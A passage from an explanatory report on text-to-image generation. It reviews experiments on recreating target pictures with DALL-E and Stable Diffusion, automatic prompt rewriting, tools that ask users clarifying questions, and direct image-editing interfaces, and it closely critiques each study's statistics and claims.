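None of these measures can replace asking people. The larger version of CLIP, which should pick up finer differences, matched the students' judgments less closely than the smaller one did. *CLPIPS* (2026) tries to address this weakness by adapting a similarity measure to users' own rankings in a recreation task.

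### Ten attempts at one picture

Jahani and colleagues ran their experiment online in December 2023. They recruited 2,059 people in the United States and kept 1,893 after removing those who did not finish the task or the survey or who submitted the same prompt five or more times in a row.

Each participant got one of 15 target pictures, which included architectural photographs, an abstract painting and a stock photo of a masked woman with a basket of groceries. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three OpenAI generators: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden language model rewriting the prompts. They didn't tell participants which one they were using. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Each earned $4, and the 20% of participants whose best image came closest to the target earned another $8.

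The generators had no memory of earlier prompts, so each prompt had to describe the whole picture. Participants had been warned of this, but many of their second prompts still referred to the first, and average scores fell on the second attempt before recovering.

Because the same prompt gives a different image each time, the researchers generated ten images for every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. These averages rose over participants' ten attempts by about 0.0011 per attempt with DALL-E 2 and 0.0021 with DALL-E 3. They would not rise this way if revising a prompt were like re-rolling dice, the comparison the Copyright Office used.

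The improvement was small, though. Nine further attempts with DALL-E 3 added about 0.019 to the score in total, while participants averaged 0.89 on the easiest target and 0.67 on the hardest. The choice of target therefore affected the score much more than the number of attempts.

Jahani and colleagues also compared each person's first attempt with their best one and found improvement in all three groups. That comparison is much weaker evidence, because the best of ten attempts can't be worse than the first, even if someone writes all ten at random.

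Successful participants mostly kept their previous prompt and built on it. After a poor result, a moderate change tended to work better than a tiny one or a fresh start. When the generator happened to return an unusually good image for a prompt, the next prompt was usually longer and closer to the one before, although participants could not tell whether the good result came from the prompt or from chance.

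Frequent users of generative AI tended to do worse than people who rarely used it, and frequent programmers also did worse. These are only correlations, but they make it unlikely that success depended mainly on already knowing prompting tricks.

### Replaying the prompts on another model

DALL-E 3 users' images scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL-E 2 users' images (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224). This is about 0.19 standard deviations, so the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. The model may have been better, or people may have written better prompts for it. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, which suggests that the extra words were descriptive.

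To separate the two causes, the researchers ran every prompt that people had written for either model on both models, several months after the original sessions. Each model again generated ten images per prompt. The researchers reran prompts even on the model they were written for, in case OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime.

| People wrote the prompts while using | Researchers ran them on | Score compared with the first row |
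|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | No clear difference |

Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 raised the score by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. Replacing those prompts with ones from DALL-E 3 users raised it by another 0.0079, or 48% (the percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding). The DALL-E 3 users' prompts gave no clear advantage on DALL-E 2, so better prompts evidently help only if the model can use them.

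The participants adapted to their tool only by changing how they asked for the target image, which stayed the same. People who change their wording to suit a model are therefore not necessarily giving up what they wanted.

The even split is only approximate. The researchers estimated the model's share by running identical prompts on two models, and the prompts' share by comparing two groups of people. The reported p-value for the prompts' share, 0.024, implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or from almost none of the gain to nearly all of it. Measured with DreamSim, the model accounted for 54% of the gain and the prompts for 45%. When the researchers rescaled the scores to allow for the difficulty of each target and attempt, the model accounted for 43% and the prompts for 56%.

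Nobody had seen any output before the first attempt, so the two groups should have written equally good prompts, and the gap between their results should have come only from the model. Yet the researchers' fitted trend puts that gap at about 0.013, more than the 0.0084 due to the model. The discrepancy is within the margin of error, but some of the apparent adaptation may be a chance difference between the groups.

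### Does a better model make people try harder?

Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical account of why people would put more work into prompts for a better model. The quality of the copy, $Q$, depends on the model's capacity $\theta$, the user's skill $s$ and the effort $x$ that goes into prompts:

$$Q = 1 - e^{-\theta s x}$$

Quality approaches 1, a perfect copy, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Effort costs $k$ per unit, so the user chooses the $x$ that makes $Q - kx$ as large as possible. At that point one more unit of effort adds exactly as much quality as it costs, so $\theta s\,e^{-\theta s x} = k$. Solving for $x$ gives

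$$x^* = \frac{\ln(\theta s/k)}{\theta s}$$

Jahani and colleagues state that this best level of effort rises with the model's capacity. In fact it rises only while $\theta s$ is below $e$ times $k$, where $e$ is about 2.718, and falls after that. If $k$ is 0.1, the turning point comes when $\theta s$ is about 0.27:

| $\theta s$ | Best effort | Resulting quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
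| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.88 |

Raising model quality from 0.12 to 0.2 more than doubles the best amount of effort to put into a prompt. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves that amount unchanged, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduces it. This makes sense because a careful prompt does little to help a very poor model, while an excellent model can get close to the target image with a short prompt.

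In the paper's appendix, the expression for the gain from changed prompts becomes negative at the same turning point, once $\theta s$ exceeds $e$ times $k$. In the last row of the table, for example, the user accepts a quality of 0.88 to save some work, although keeping up the old effort of 3.5 would have raised it to 0.94.

The appendix also derives that skilled users gain more from adapting their prompts, provided that effort is not too burdensome. But under that condition, the formula implies that everyone puts in less effort as models improve, so "gaining more" can only mean losing less quality from the reduced effort. The experiment found no clear relation between skill and the benefit of adapting.

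The replay data, not the formula, therefore support the finding that people wrote better prompts for DALL-E 3. The formula also gives no reason to expect an even split at the next upgrade. It implies that people will put less into their prompts once models are good enough.

### Twenty students and a score on the screen

Trinh and colleagues ran a much smaller, in-person study in late 2024 with 20 university students. Each student tried to recreate ten target images, with ten attempts per image, which produced 2,000 prompts. The images showed astronauts, cats, robots, men and women.

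The researchers generated the targets with Stable Diffusion 3, the model that the students then used, and fixed the seed, a number that determines the random noise from which the image starts. The same prompt therefore always gave the same image, and every target could be reproduced with the right prompt. Jahani and colleagues took their targets from stock-image sites, so there may have been no prompt that would make DALL-E produce a close match, as can also happen when someone has a picture in mind.

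Trinh and colleagues rescaled the automatic scores from 0 to 1 and estimated how each attempt compared with the tenth. They left out ImageHash because its scores matched the students' judgments so poorly. They also counted how often students ranked each attempt closest to the target.

| Attempt | Score compared with the tenth | Times ranked closest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.053 | 12 |
| 2 | −0.046 | 9 |
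| 3 | −0.032 | 9 |
| 4 | −0.025 | 7 |
| 5 | −0.025 | 10 |
| 6 | −0.023 | 11 |
| 7 | −0.018 | 13 |
| 8 | −0.007 | 14 |
| 9 | −0.001 | 21 |
| 10 | 0 | 44 |

The longer version of *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* defines the adjusted score in a footnote so that higher means more similar. The negative early scores therefore mean that the early images were worse than the tenth, which fits both the paper's conclusion and the students' rankings. The conference version is easy to misread because it calls the early scores "lower (improved)", as if a negative number were good.

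Trinh and colleagues conclude that the gains flatten after about the sixth attempt, because scores from the seventh onwards did not differ significantly from those on the tenth. This is weak evidence of a plateau, since the later attempts would also score close to the last one if the students were improving steadily. The estimates rose by 0.030 from the first attempt to the sixth and by 0.023 from the sixth to the tenth, almost the same rate per attempt. The students clearly improved, but the data hardly show when they would have stopped improving.

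The students ranked one of their last two attempts closest to the given image in 65 of 150 cases, compared with the 30 expected by chance. This supports the idea that they were improving, although the researchers acknowledge that the fixed limit of ten attempts may have biased the later ones. In the other 85 cases, the closest image came earlier. Keeping only the tenth image would have meant losing the closest one in 106 cases, so it is useful to save earlier versions.

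For half the targets, the students also saw a similarity score after each attempt, in green if it had improved and red if it had worsened. They had passed a short quiz on what the score meant, but seeing it made no detectable difference to their results or to how fast they improved. One plausible reason is that students could see from the score that an image had got worse, but not what to change. With only 20 students, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

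### When software rewrites the prompt

By default, DALL-E 3 used the language model GPT-4 to add detail to each prompt before generating an image. Jahani and colleagues allowed this in one of their three groups. In the main DALL-E 3 group, they added a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 not to change the prompt. Neither group knew about any of this.

The group with full rewriting beat the DALL-E 2 group by only 0.0069, compared with 0.0164 for the main DALL-E 3 group. Rewriting thus removed 58% of the gain, with a 95% interval of 40% to 76%. The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

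Despite the hidden instruction, GPT-4 still altered 59% of the prompts in the main group, though less heavily. The experiment therefore compared light rewriting with heavy rewriting, so the 58% figure may understate the harm that rewriting does in this task.

The loss probably occurred because GPT-4 had never seen the target, so every detail it added was a guess. In a separate test, the researchers gave the target pictures to GPT-4V, a version of the model that accepts images, and asked it to write the prompts. On the target that participants found easiest, GPT-4V's prompts averaged 0.94, while the participants' prompts averaged 0.89. AI can evidently describe a picture well when it is given one, but people can't give it a picture they have only imagined.

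Automatic prompt rewriting does much better when the test is how closely the image matches the prompt. *MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built at Google, which needs only a first prompt from the user. A language model expands the prompt according to general advice on prompting and also turns the original wording into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a book?" After each image, a model answers the questions and proposes changes to the prompt where the answer is no. The system also checks whether the new image is better than the best one so far. On a set of difficult prompts, an automatic score for how well the image fits the original wording rose from 0.83 to 0.92.

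Wan and colleagues report that a language model can override the request when it revises a prompt over several rounds. If the prompt describes something fantastical, the model may treat the scene as illogical and "fix" it. Each round builds on the one before, so small departures can accumulate. The researchers call this "semantic drift". Unlike intent drift, it changes the prompt even though the person may still want the same thing.

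Maestro checks each rewritten prompt against a list of questions drawn from the original prompt and corrects any violations. In a direct comparison, the version with this check had a modest advantage over the version without it. But the check can't protect details the user left out of the original prompt. One sample prompt asks for a studio close-up of an antique book with gold lettering on the cover. The first rewrite added a polished mahogany table, drifting dust and a dark oak bookshelf. One question on the list asked whether the background was uncluttered, which could catch the bookshelf. No question covered the table, so the check would not help someone who had pictured the book on bare stone.

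The evaluation has the same limitation. Three of the researchers' colleagues compared pairs of images with the prompt beside them, but they could not know what the prompt's writer had pictured.

*Test-time Prompt Refinement for Text-to-Image Models* (Khan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system. On a benchmark that checks whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, three rounds of refinement raised DALL-E 3's score from 60 to 68 out of 100. In one example, the original prompt was for an oil painting of a couple in evening wear, caught in a downpour with no umbrellas. The first rewrite of the prompt added a vintage car in the background, which nobody had requested, and the third included an instruction to make the car "slightly more prominent".

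Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken correction can persist from round to round. In one failed run, a matte black pineapple turned teal. The language models that rewrite prompts also differ in how literally they take an odd request. For a photo of a train above a potted plant, one model's prompt produced a correct but strange picture, while GPT-4o's produced a more natural-looking one.

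These benchmark gains are compatible with the 58% loss because added detail helps when any good picture that fits the words will do, but hurts when someone has a particular picture in mind. A person who wants a cheerful birthday card may well benefit from the same hidden rewrite that would spoil the organiser's quiet lawn. If people could see the rewritten prompt, they could at least delete the vintage car. The tool could also ask the user questions before generating, as in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026).

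### Older models and a target that stays put

All these results come from models that are now old. Jahani and colleagues collected their prompts in 2023 with DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, and Trinh and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024. The main tests of Maestro used Imagen 3 and Gemini 1.5. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either recreation experiment with a 2026 image model.

Repeating the experiment with current tools could well give different numbers, because many of them let people revise an image in conversation instead of describing the whole picture again at every attempt. Many also accept pictures as input, so a participant could upload the target. The split between 0.0084 and 0.0079 is therefore best read as describing only the upgrade tested. The replay method would work for any two models that take text prompts, and researchers with saved prompts could apply it with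 little effort.

Newer models would not remove the main limit, which is that the researchers supplied the target and kept it on the screen. Participants had no reason to change their aim and a bonus for sticking to it, so the first gap and the present gap were the same by design. If someone recreating the grocery photo got an image with warmer light and liked it better than the original, she might have kept it at home, as the organiser kept the street lamp, but in the experiment the change could only lower her score. Participants could steer a generator a little closer to a fixed picture, but the studies did not test whether they would have held on to a picture of their own.

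Researchers could test that by having people sketch or choose a picture of their own, taking it away while they work with the generator, and offering it again at the end.

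## Tools that ask users questions before they generate

In the recreation experiments, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without access to the target picture. The details it added were guesses, and the images came out less like the target. A tool could instead ask the user about such details. A designer hired to make the concert poster would ask about the mood, the crowd and the lettering before drawing anything, and several research groups have built image tools that similarly ask questions first.

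Questions like these should help most when the organiser has a picture in mind but can't describe it, because recognising the right option is easier than finding the words for it. If she has no picture in mind, a question about what sort of street lamp she wants may lead her to pick one and like it, even though she hadn't wanted a lamp before the tool asked.

### How Adaptive Prompt Elicitation picks a question

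Xinyi Wen and four colleagues describe one such tool in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*. Their example is Sarah, a hiker who types "an app icon for hiking". The tool asks what the main visual element should be and shows her images of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. She clicks on a mountain, and the tool asks another question. She can edit its growing list of requirements at any time, or have it generate the icon.

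Each round works like this:

1. The tool keeps a partial list of requirements, such as "main element: mountain". At the start, the list holds only what the prompt stated.
2. A language model reads the list and proposes other features that might matter. For a portrait, these might include the direction of the gaze.
3. The language model makes up a number of complete intentions that all fit the list so far, perhaps a flat green mountain on white and a realistic peak at dawn. The tool uses these samples to estimate how likely the user is to want each option.
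4. The tool drafts several multiple-choice questions, scores them and keeps the best one.
5. It generates an image for each option. The images share the same random seed and settings, and only the wording for the feature in question differs. The user can also choose "Other" and type an answer.
6. The answer joins the list, and the language model makes up new samples that fit it.

When Sarah asks for the icon, a language model writes advice on prompting that particular image generator, then uses that advice to turn the whole list into a prompt.

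The score for a question about a feature $v$ is

$$\text{score} = \alpha_v H, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the user wants option $i$, and $\alpha_v$ weights the feature by how much it affects the overall match. The Shannon entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. It is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero when the outcome is certain.

Suppose the tool is choosing between two questions about the hiking icon, with these invented numbers:

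| Question | Probabilities | Entropy | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which main element? | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.92 bits | 0.9 | 1.73 |
| Which of two palettes? | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.88 bits | 0.5 | 0.44 |

The tool asks about the main element, because it is less sure of the answer and the answer matters more.

### What the score can miss

The probabilities and weights are both a language model's guesses, so the tool is least likely to ask about unusual wishes. If every sample shows a hike in daylight, for example, the entropy for the time of day is zero and the tool has no reason to ask about it. A club that walks by moonlight will then get a sunny icon unless Sarah thinks to add the requirement herself.

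The score also favours questions with many options. A more direct way to value a question is to ask how much better the result is likely to be once the answer is known. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use this approach, which in simplified notation is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)]$$

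where $U(y)$ is how good a result $y$ is for the user and $o$ is the answer. The first term is the best the tool can expect to do after hearing the answer, and the second is the best it can expect to do by guessing now.

The two methods can favor different questions. Say the tool could ask whether the icon should include a person (two equally likely answers, weight 1) or which of five border styles to use (five equally likely answers, weight 0.45). The entropy scores are 1.00 for the person and 1.04 for the border, so the tool asks about the border. But if a wrong guess loses the feature's full weight, asking about the person avoids an expected loss of 0.5, since a guess would be wrong half the time. Asking about the border avoids an expected loss of only 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36.

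The weights are hard to estimate because they depend on what the picture is for. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assume that the food matters more than the type of wood in a picture of breakfast on a wooden table. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that the table in a breakfast scene probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Someone who forgets to describe the table could easily forget to mention the catalogue too.

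### Results with simulated users

Wen and colleagues first tested their tool with a language model playing the user. They used 30 varied pictures from a benchmark called DesignBench, where the simulated user could see the target picture, and 29 professional design tasks from IDEA-Bench, where it had a detailed written brief. They compared the final images with reference images using DreamSim and DINOv2, another image network. The IDEA-Bench averages were:

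| Method | DINOv2 | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.471 | 0.554 |
| Automatic rewriting without questions | 0.513 | 0.557 |
| Questions a language model chose freely | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| Questions chosen by weighted entropy | 0.613 | 0.621 |

The full method improved on the original prompt by 30% on DINOv2 and 12% on DreamSim, while automatic rewriting helped much less. On DesignBench, the four methods performed about equally, with DINOv2 scores between 0.664 and 0.679.

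Wen and colleagues suggest that professional tasks benefit more because they involve more decisions. The original prompts also did worse on IDEA-Bench, which left more room to improve. They made the IDEA-Bench reference images with FLUX.1 and ran the tests with a fast version of the same generator, so the images were probably easier to match.

Most of the gain came from asking questions at all. Questions that a language model chose freely accounted for 0.125 of the 0.142 improvement on DINOv2, or 88%. The entropy rule added the remaining 0.017, which is small compared with the margins of error of about 0.14 on each average.

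The results also varied by type of task. The DINOv2 score for posters rose from 0.319 to 0.586. For interiors it rose from 0.362 to 0.671, but automatic rewriting alone had already reached 0.619. For business cards, freely chosen questions scored higher than the entropy rule (0.577 versus 0.499). Each type had only about three tasks, so these differences might not appear in a larger test.

Hahn and colleagues had tried a similar rule two years earlier. Their tools turn a prompt into a *belief graph*, a diagram of the things that might be in the picture, with a probability and an importance score for each. For a homemade breakfast, the graph might give a 35% chance that the user wants a fork. One version asked about the item with the highest product of importance and entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Another gave the graph to a language model, which wrote the question. The third gave the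 language model only the conversation and instructions to avoid repeating questions, reduce uncertainty, stay relevant and be easy to answer.

Each version put 15 questions to a simulated user. An automatic score then measured how well the image fitted a full description of the target, and human raters picked the image whose content was closest to the target. The results on DesignBench were:

| Version | Automatic score | Times raters ranked it closest |
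|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.353 | 12.7% |
| Importance times entropy | 0.685 | 19.0% |
| Language model with belief graph | 0.855 | 31.7% |
| Language model with principles only | 0.955 | 36.5% |

The version with the explicit rule did worst of the three that asked questions, here and on most other measures. It sometimes asked about details already in the prompt, such as whether there was a cake. The simplest version did best, partly because it packed several questions into one. A simulated user can answer about a cake's stand, colour and shape all at once with no extra effort, so comparing versions by number of questions favours those that combine them.

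Hahn and colleagues report that raters preferred an image from one of the questioning versions in more than 80% of cases, but random choices would give 75% because three of the four images came from those versions. On the two other sets of pictures, raters ranked the image made without questions closest in content 18% and 22% of the time, against 25% by chance. The questions helped, but raters saw a smaller difference than the automatic scores suggest.

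Hahn and colleagues also surveyed 143 regular users of image generators. About 60% thought clarifying questions were likely or very likely to help them, and another 32% thought they could. These were expectations about a proposed feature, so they don't show that it worked.

### A trial in which people brought their own ideas

Wen and colleagues also ran a trial with 128 people recruited online. Each person got one of eight loose tasks, such as designing a poster for an event or picturing an ideal room, and came up with their own idea for it. Half used the questioning tool for up to 15 minutes, while the other half had the same time to write and revise prompts by hand.

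Participants then rated their agreement with pairs of statements, one favourable and one unfavourable, from 1 to 7. The statements covered the capability, instruction and intentionality gaps that Subramonyam and colleagues described, and whether the system helped people imagine other possible images.

| Topic | By hand | With questions | Effect size $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 4.45 | 5.48 | 0.36 |
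| Instruction gap | 5.09 | 5.85 | 0.50 |
| Intentionality gap | 3.88 | 4.91 | 0.41 |
| Imagining other images | 4.81 | 5.59 | 0.30 |
| Total | 18.23 | 21.84 | |

All four differences were statistically significant. An effect size of 0.50 means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person who used the questioning tool would have given the higher rating 75% of the time, counting ties as half. An effect size of 0.30 means 65% of the time.

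The headline result, 19.8% higher perceived alignment, comes from dividing one total rating by the other. Because the lowest possible total is 4 rather than 0, the increase is clearer as 3.6 points on a scale from 4 to 28.

At best, these ratings reflect the present gap. One statement was that the system "helped me clarify what I wanted from the image", and another was that it suggested a wider range of possibilities. A person whose idea changed completely because of the questions could agree strongly with both. Only one statement was about an image failing to match what the person "had aimed for", and participants judged that afterwards from memory. Nobody compared the final images with a record of what participants had wanted at the start.

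One participant began with a 21-word prompt for a large, bright bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. Six rounds later, the prompt had 160 words, and the room had pastel murals, bold pop art, glossy white furniture and lights under the bed. The room still had everything in the original request, but the murals and pop art could be things the person had always wanted, details they had left open, or ideas that came from the tool's options. Another participant said a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that", which could fit any of these explanations.

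Participants picked one of the options they were given in 645 of 676 answers, and 46 of the 64 people using the tool never typed their own answer. Wen and colleagues note that the options may have covered what people wanted, or that typing may have been too much trouble. People may also have settled for the nearest option, or come to want it once they saw it.

People using the tool needed fewer attempts at the full image, 4.9 on average compared with 8.1. But they also answered about 11 questions each, most of which came with several generated images, so they probably looked at more pictures overall. Each picture also had colours and a composition that nobody had asked about, which could anchor people too.

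The trial found no significant difference in workload, and participants rated 53% of the questions useful. The trial can't show how much the questions contributed, because the tool also wrote the prompts and displayed an editable list of requirements. A third group with automatic rewriting but no questions would have helped separate these effects.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people already have preferences to uncover, and suggest that other approaches may suit open-ended exploration better. One way to check this assumption is to ask people about each suggestion separately. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a study of interfaces that draw out what users want, does this with a questionnaire in which people report whether each point was "already on my mind" or whether "seeing it gave me the idea". Their memories may be unreliable, but the question at least distinguishes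 intentions they already had from ones the suggestions prompted.

### Questions about a picture the user can see

Pranav M R and colleagues measured the first gap directly by giving people a target. In their preregistered study, 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant then wrote a description, which a generator turned into a single image. The researchers compared a small language model with a version they had trained to ask useful questions.

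The final image was closer to the photograph than an image made from the participant's own prompt, by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one. These figures use a different similarity measure from the earlier recreation experiments, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. Participants answered 2.8 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. They finished about a minute and a half sooner with the trained assistant, although those conversations contained more words because both the questions and the answers were longer.

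The trained assistant's advantage was clear when people answered three to five questions, but not when they answered none or one. This suggests that the answers improved the image, not just that the assistant had become better at guessing. People had the photograph in front of them and a typical first prompt was 74 words long, but they still left out details that the right questions could recover.

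So questions can reduce the first gap a little when the target is fixed and visible. But Pranav M R and colleagues point out that real requests often involve preferences that change and choices that people would rather leave to the assistant.

Participants may have stopped sooner with the trained assistant because they felt they had said enough. Other tools use cruder rules for when to stop asking. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025) describes a system for designers' clients that asks follow-up questions only if an answer is shorter than 60 characters.

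### Asking before any picture appears

Google DeepMind's Proactive Co-Creator asks questions in words before it generates any pictures. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) argue that a polished first image anchors people, who then edit the model's image instead of developing their own idea. Wang also worked with Hahn on the earlier agents, and the new tool keeps the belief graph from those agents.

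For the prompt "a cat hosting a party for its bunny friends", the tool draws a diagram with solid borders around the cat and the bunnies, and dashed borders around anything it inferred, such as a patio. It also asks three questions, each with three to five possible answers and a "You Decide" button that leaves the choice to the AI. The user can set how freely the tool invents details. Before generating anything, it shows the rewritten prompt beside the original, so the user could easily spot and delete an unwanted addition like the vintage car in the rainy painting.

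Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried it for 30 minutes, and five of them worked in AI research or engineering. There was no control group. Participants rated the tool's effect on a scale from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), where 3 meant no change:

| What participants rated | Mean |
|---|---|
| Agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their outcomes | 4.09 |
| Control over the creative process | 3.89 |
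| Ownership | 3.22 |
| Authorship, the willingness to claim public credit | 2.75 |

The authorship score corresponds to a slight decrease on average. Four people reported a lot of ownership and four reported little. One of those who reported little had been exploring without an idea of their own, and thought they might have felt more ownership if they had started with one.

Another participant felt no ownership because the tool had offered options at every step, and by the end no longer knew if the result was "what I wanted in the first place". This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that written options can steer people even without a picture to anchor them. A designer who also felt little ownership said the questions revealed things they hadn't thought through, but the tool's notifications took them out of a creative frame of mind.

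The study didn't test whether asking questions first reduces anchoring, because no participants saw an image first for comparison. Wang and Pushkarna recommend a controlled experiment that makes this comparison.

### When the user's standards move

Adaptive Prompt Elicitation treats each answer as final, so once Sarah has picked a palette, the entropy for that feature drops to zero. This makes sense if she has a fixed preference and reports it reliably. But if her click matches her real preference only 80% of the time, her answer has an entropy of 0.96 bits, of which 0.72 is noise. The palette question then gives the tool only 0.24 bits of information about what she wants, instead of the 0.88 it seemed to provide.

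People's judgements can be quite unsteady even when nothing has changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, the researchers rated six AI-generated ideas and one written by a human. The human idea was the same both times, but nobody had told the researchers it would be repeated.

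Between the two rounds, the team adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to select the next set of AI ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set on a scale from 0 to 10, but the rating of the unchanged human idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After the team subtracted each person's change on the human idea, the AI ideas scored 0.16 points lower than before, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

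The study doesn't firmly establish that the group's standards changed. The 0.44-point rise was not statistically significant (95% interval: −0.12 to 1.01), and the interval for the corrected result allows for a real improvement in the AI ideas. The evidence that individuals rate inconsistently is stronger. The team estimated that one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the change could be clearly distinguished from noise.

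Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight people gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria. If the same is true of pictures, a tool might do better to rely on the organiser's priorities, such as mood over detail, than on any single click. This is a guess, because the study covered scientific ideas over several weeks, while a poster session lasts minutes, and it measured how people judge finished proposals rather than what they want to make.

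Trials of image tools would benefit from an equivalent of the unchanged idea, which none of the trials described here had. Before and after using the tool, the organiser could rate how well two fixed posters, one very loud and one very quiet, match what she wants. If she had only become easier to please, both ratings would rise. If her intention had moved from 2 to 6 on the loudness scale, the loud poster's rating would rise and the quiet one's would fall. Seeing the posters beforehand might also influence her, so a comparison group should see them too.

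## Changing the image directly, over one edit or many

Once a poster is on the screen, the organiser no longer has to describe the whole thing. She can point to the lettering she dislikes, draw where the blankets should go, or ask for a darker sky. These edits can convey parts of her intention that a longer prompt would miss. But they start from a picture the model made, and each one may change parts she liked.

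### What an edit conveys that a prompt does not

The simplest way to revise is to choose among variants. Picking one image out of four gives the tool at most two bits of information, much less than a sentence does, but it lets the organiser express a preference she can't put into words, such as for a particular kind of dusk. Her choice doesn't show which feature she preferred, or whether she likes any of the four.

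To repaint a region, she marks part of the image and the model regenerates only that part. Marking it shows where the problem is without an awkward description such as "the third person from the left, behind the lamp", and implies that everything else should stay the same. Kent Keirsey made his registered image this way. Repainting helps less with mood or colour, which depend on the whole picture.

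A sketch shows position, proportion and empty space. Thousands of layouts fit the phrase "plenty of empty space", and a few pencil lines can rule out most of them. But the tool has to infer how closely to follow the lines, since a wobbly circle may be a rough drawing of a round head or a head that is meant to be wobbly.

A user can adjust a named property, such as crowd size on a slider, to specify how much of it she wants. The properties also show her how the tool has interpreted her request before it draws anything, but she can adjust only those the tool offers.

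An edit instruction like "make the lettering plainer" is still a prompt, but it refers to a picture that she and the model both have. By mentioning only the lettering, she implies that the rest is fine.

On a live canvas, the image updates as the user draws. She can see what each stroke does, make many small corrections, and stop when the image looks right. Of these methods, this is the closest to Schön's account of designers, who judge each move by its consequences before making the next.

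### Drawing while the model works

*LACE* (Huang, Ning and Cheng, 2025) adds this kind of continuous generation to Adobe Photoshop. It takes snapshots of the canvas and keeps producing new versions in the background. A weight from 0 to 1 sets how strongly the artist's own work influences these versions. The artist can import any version as a separate layer, keep the good parts and continue working, and later versions build on the result.

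The researchers ran a pilot with 21 volunteers aged 20 to 27, whose Photoshop experience ranged from under a year to more than four years. Each person tried three ways of working, for up to 15 minutes each:

- taking turns with the model, which made a fresh image every time
- taking turns, with each image building on the last
- using LACE's continuous mode, with the option of taking turns as well

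The researchers supplied the subjects for the images, such as a man reaching for a painting in a gallery while a dog sniffs another artwork on the floor. On 7-point scales, participants rated the continuous mode significantly higher than both kinds of turn-taking for ownership, usability and whether the result was art. The effects were large by conventional standards.

Participants also rated how well the result met their expectations, the measure closest to intent, but Huang and colleagues do not list it among the significant differences. So the pilot suggests that people felt the work was more their own, not that it came closer to what they had meant.

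The live updates may not explain the difference in ownership. One participant credited Photoshop's layers, which let them keep elements from different images, and the pilot can't separate the effect of layers from that of continuous generation. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that grouping purely parallel work with mixed work hides how people switched between the two.

People preferred LACE's continuous mode for the gallery scene and for an abstract composition, but preferred taking turns with the model for a pixel-art city. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how clear a vision people had, since those who lacked one let the model produce a first image. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, a bustling pixel-art city takes a lot of work to draw by hand.

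### Separating exploring from refining

*Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, introduces HAICo, a tool with two modes. In the exploring mode, a user describes the task and gets a grid of cards, each with a small picture and a short description of an idea. One card for a poster about phone use borrowed from the "interrupting cow" meme. The user generates a full image only after choosing or writing an idea.

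In the refining mode, the user types a change and the tool turns it into named properties with menus. For example, one request was to give the students in the background something more fun to do. The results included a menu for the cow's role, with options such as a friendly mascot and a playful coach. The user can rewrite the options before generating the next version.

Twenty-four people each made posters with HAICo and with ChatGPT, for two different campaigns. Most of them worked or studied in computing, and none had formal training in art. The researchers varied the order of the tools and used the same OpenAI image models in both, so a better image generator doesn't explain the results:

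| Measure | ChatGPT | HAICo |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the posters, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.41 | 3.22 |
| Variety among one person's posters | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Separate ideas tried | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Refinement prompts per idea | 2.94 | 1.56 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 64.2 | 81.3 |

All five differences were statistically significant. Variety here is the average distance between the images' CLIP embeddings. Raters found the two sets of posters about equally useful for promoting the campaign. Four of the five raters had also taken part in the study, but they didn't know which tool had made each poster.

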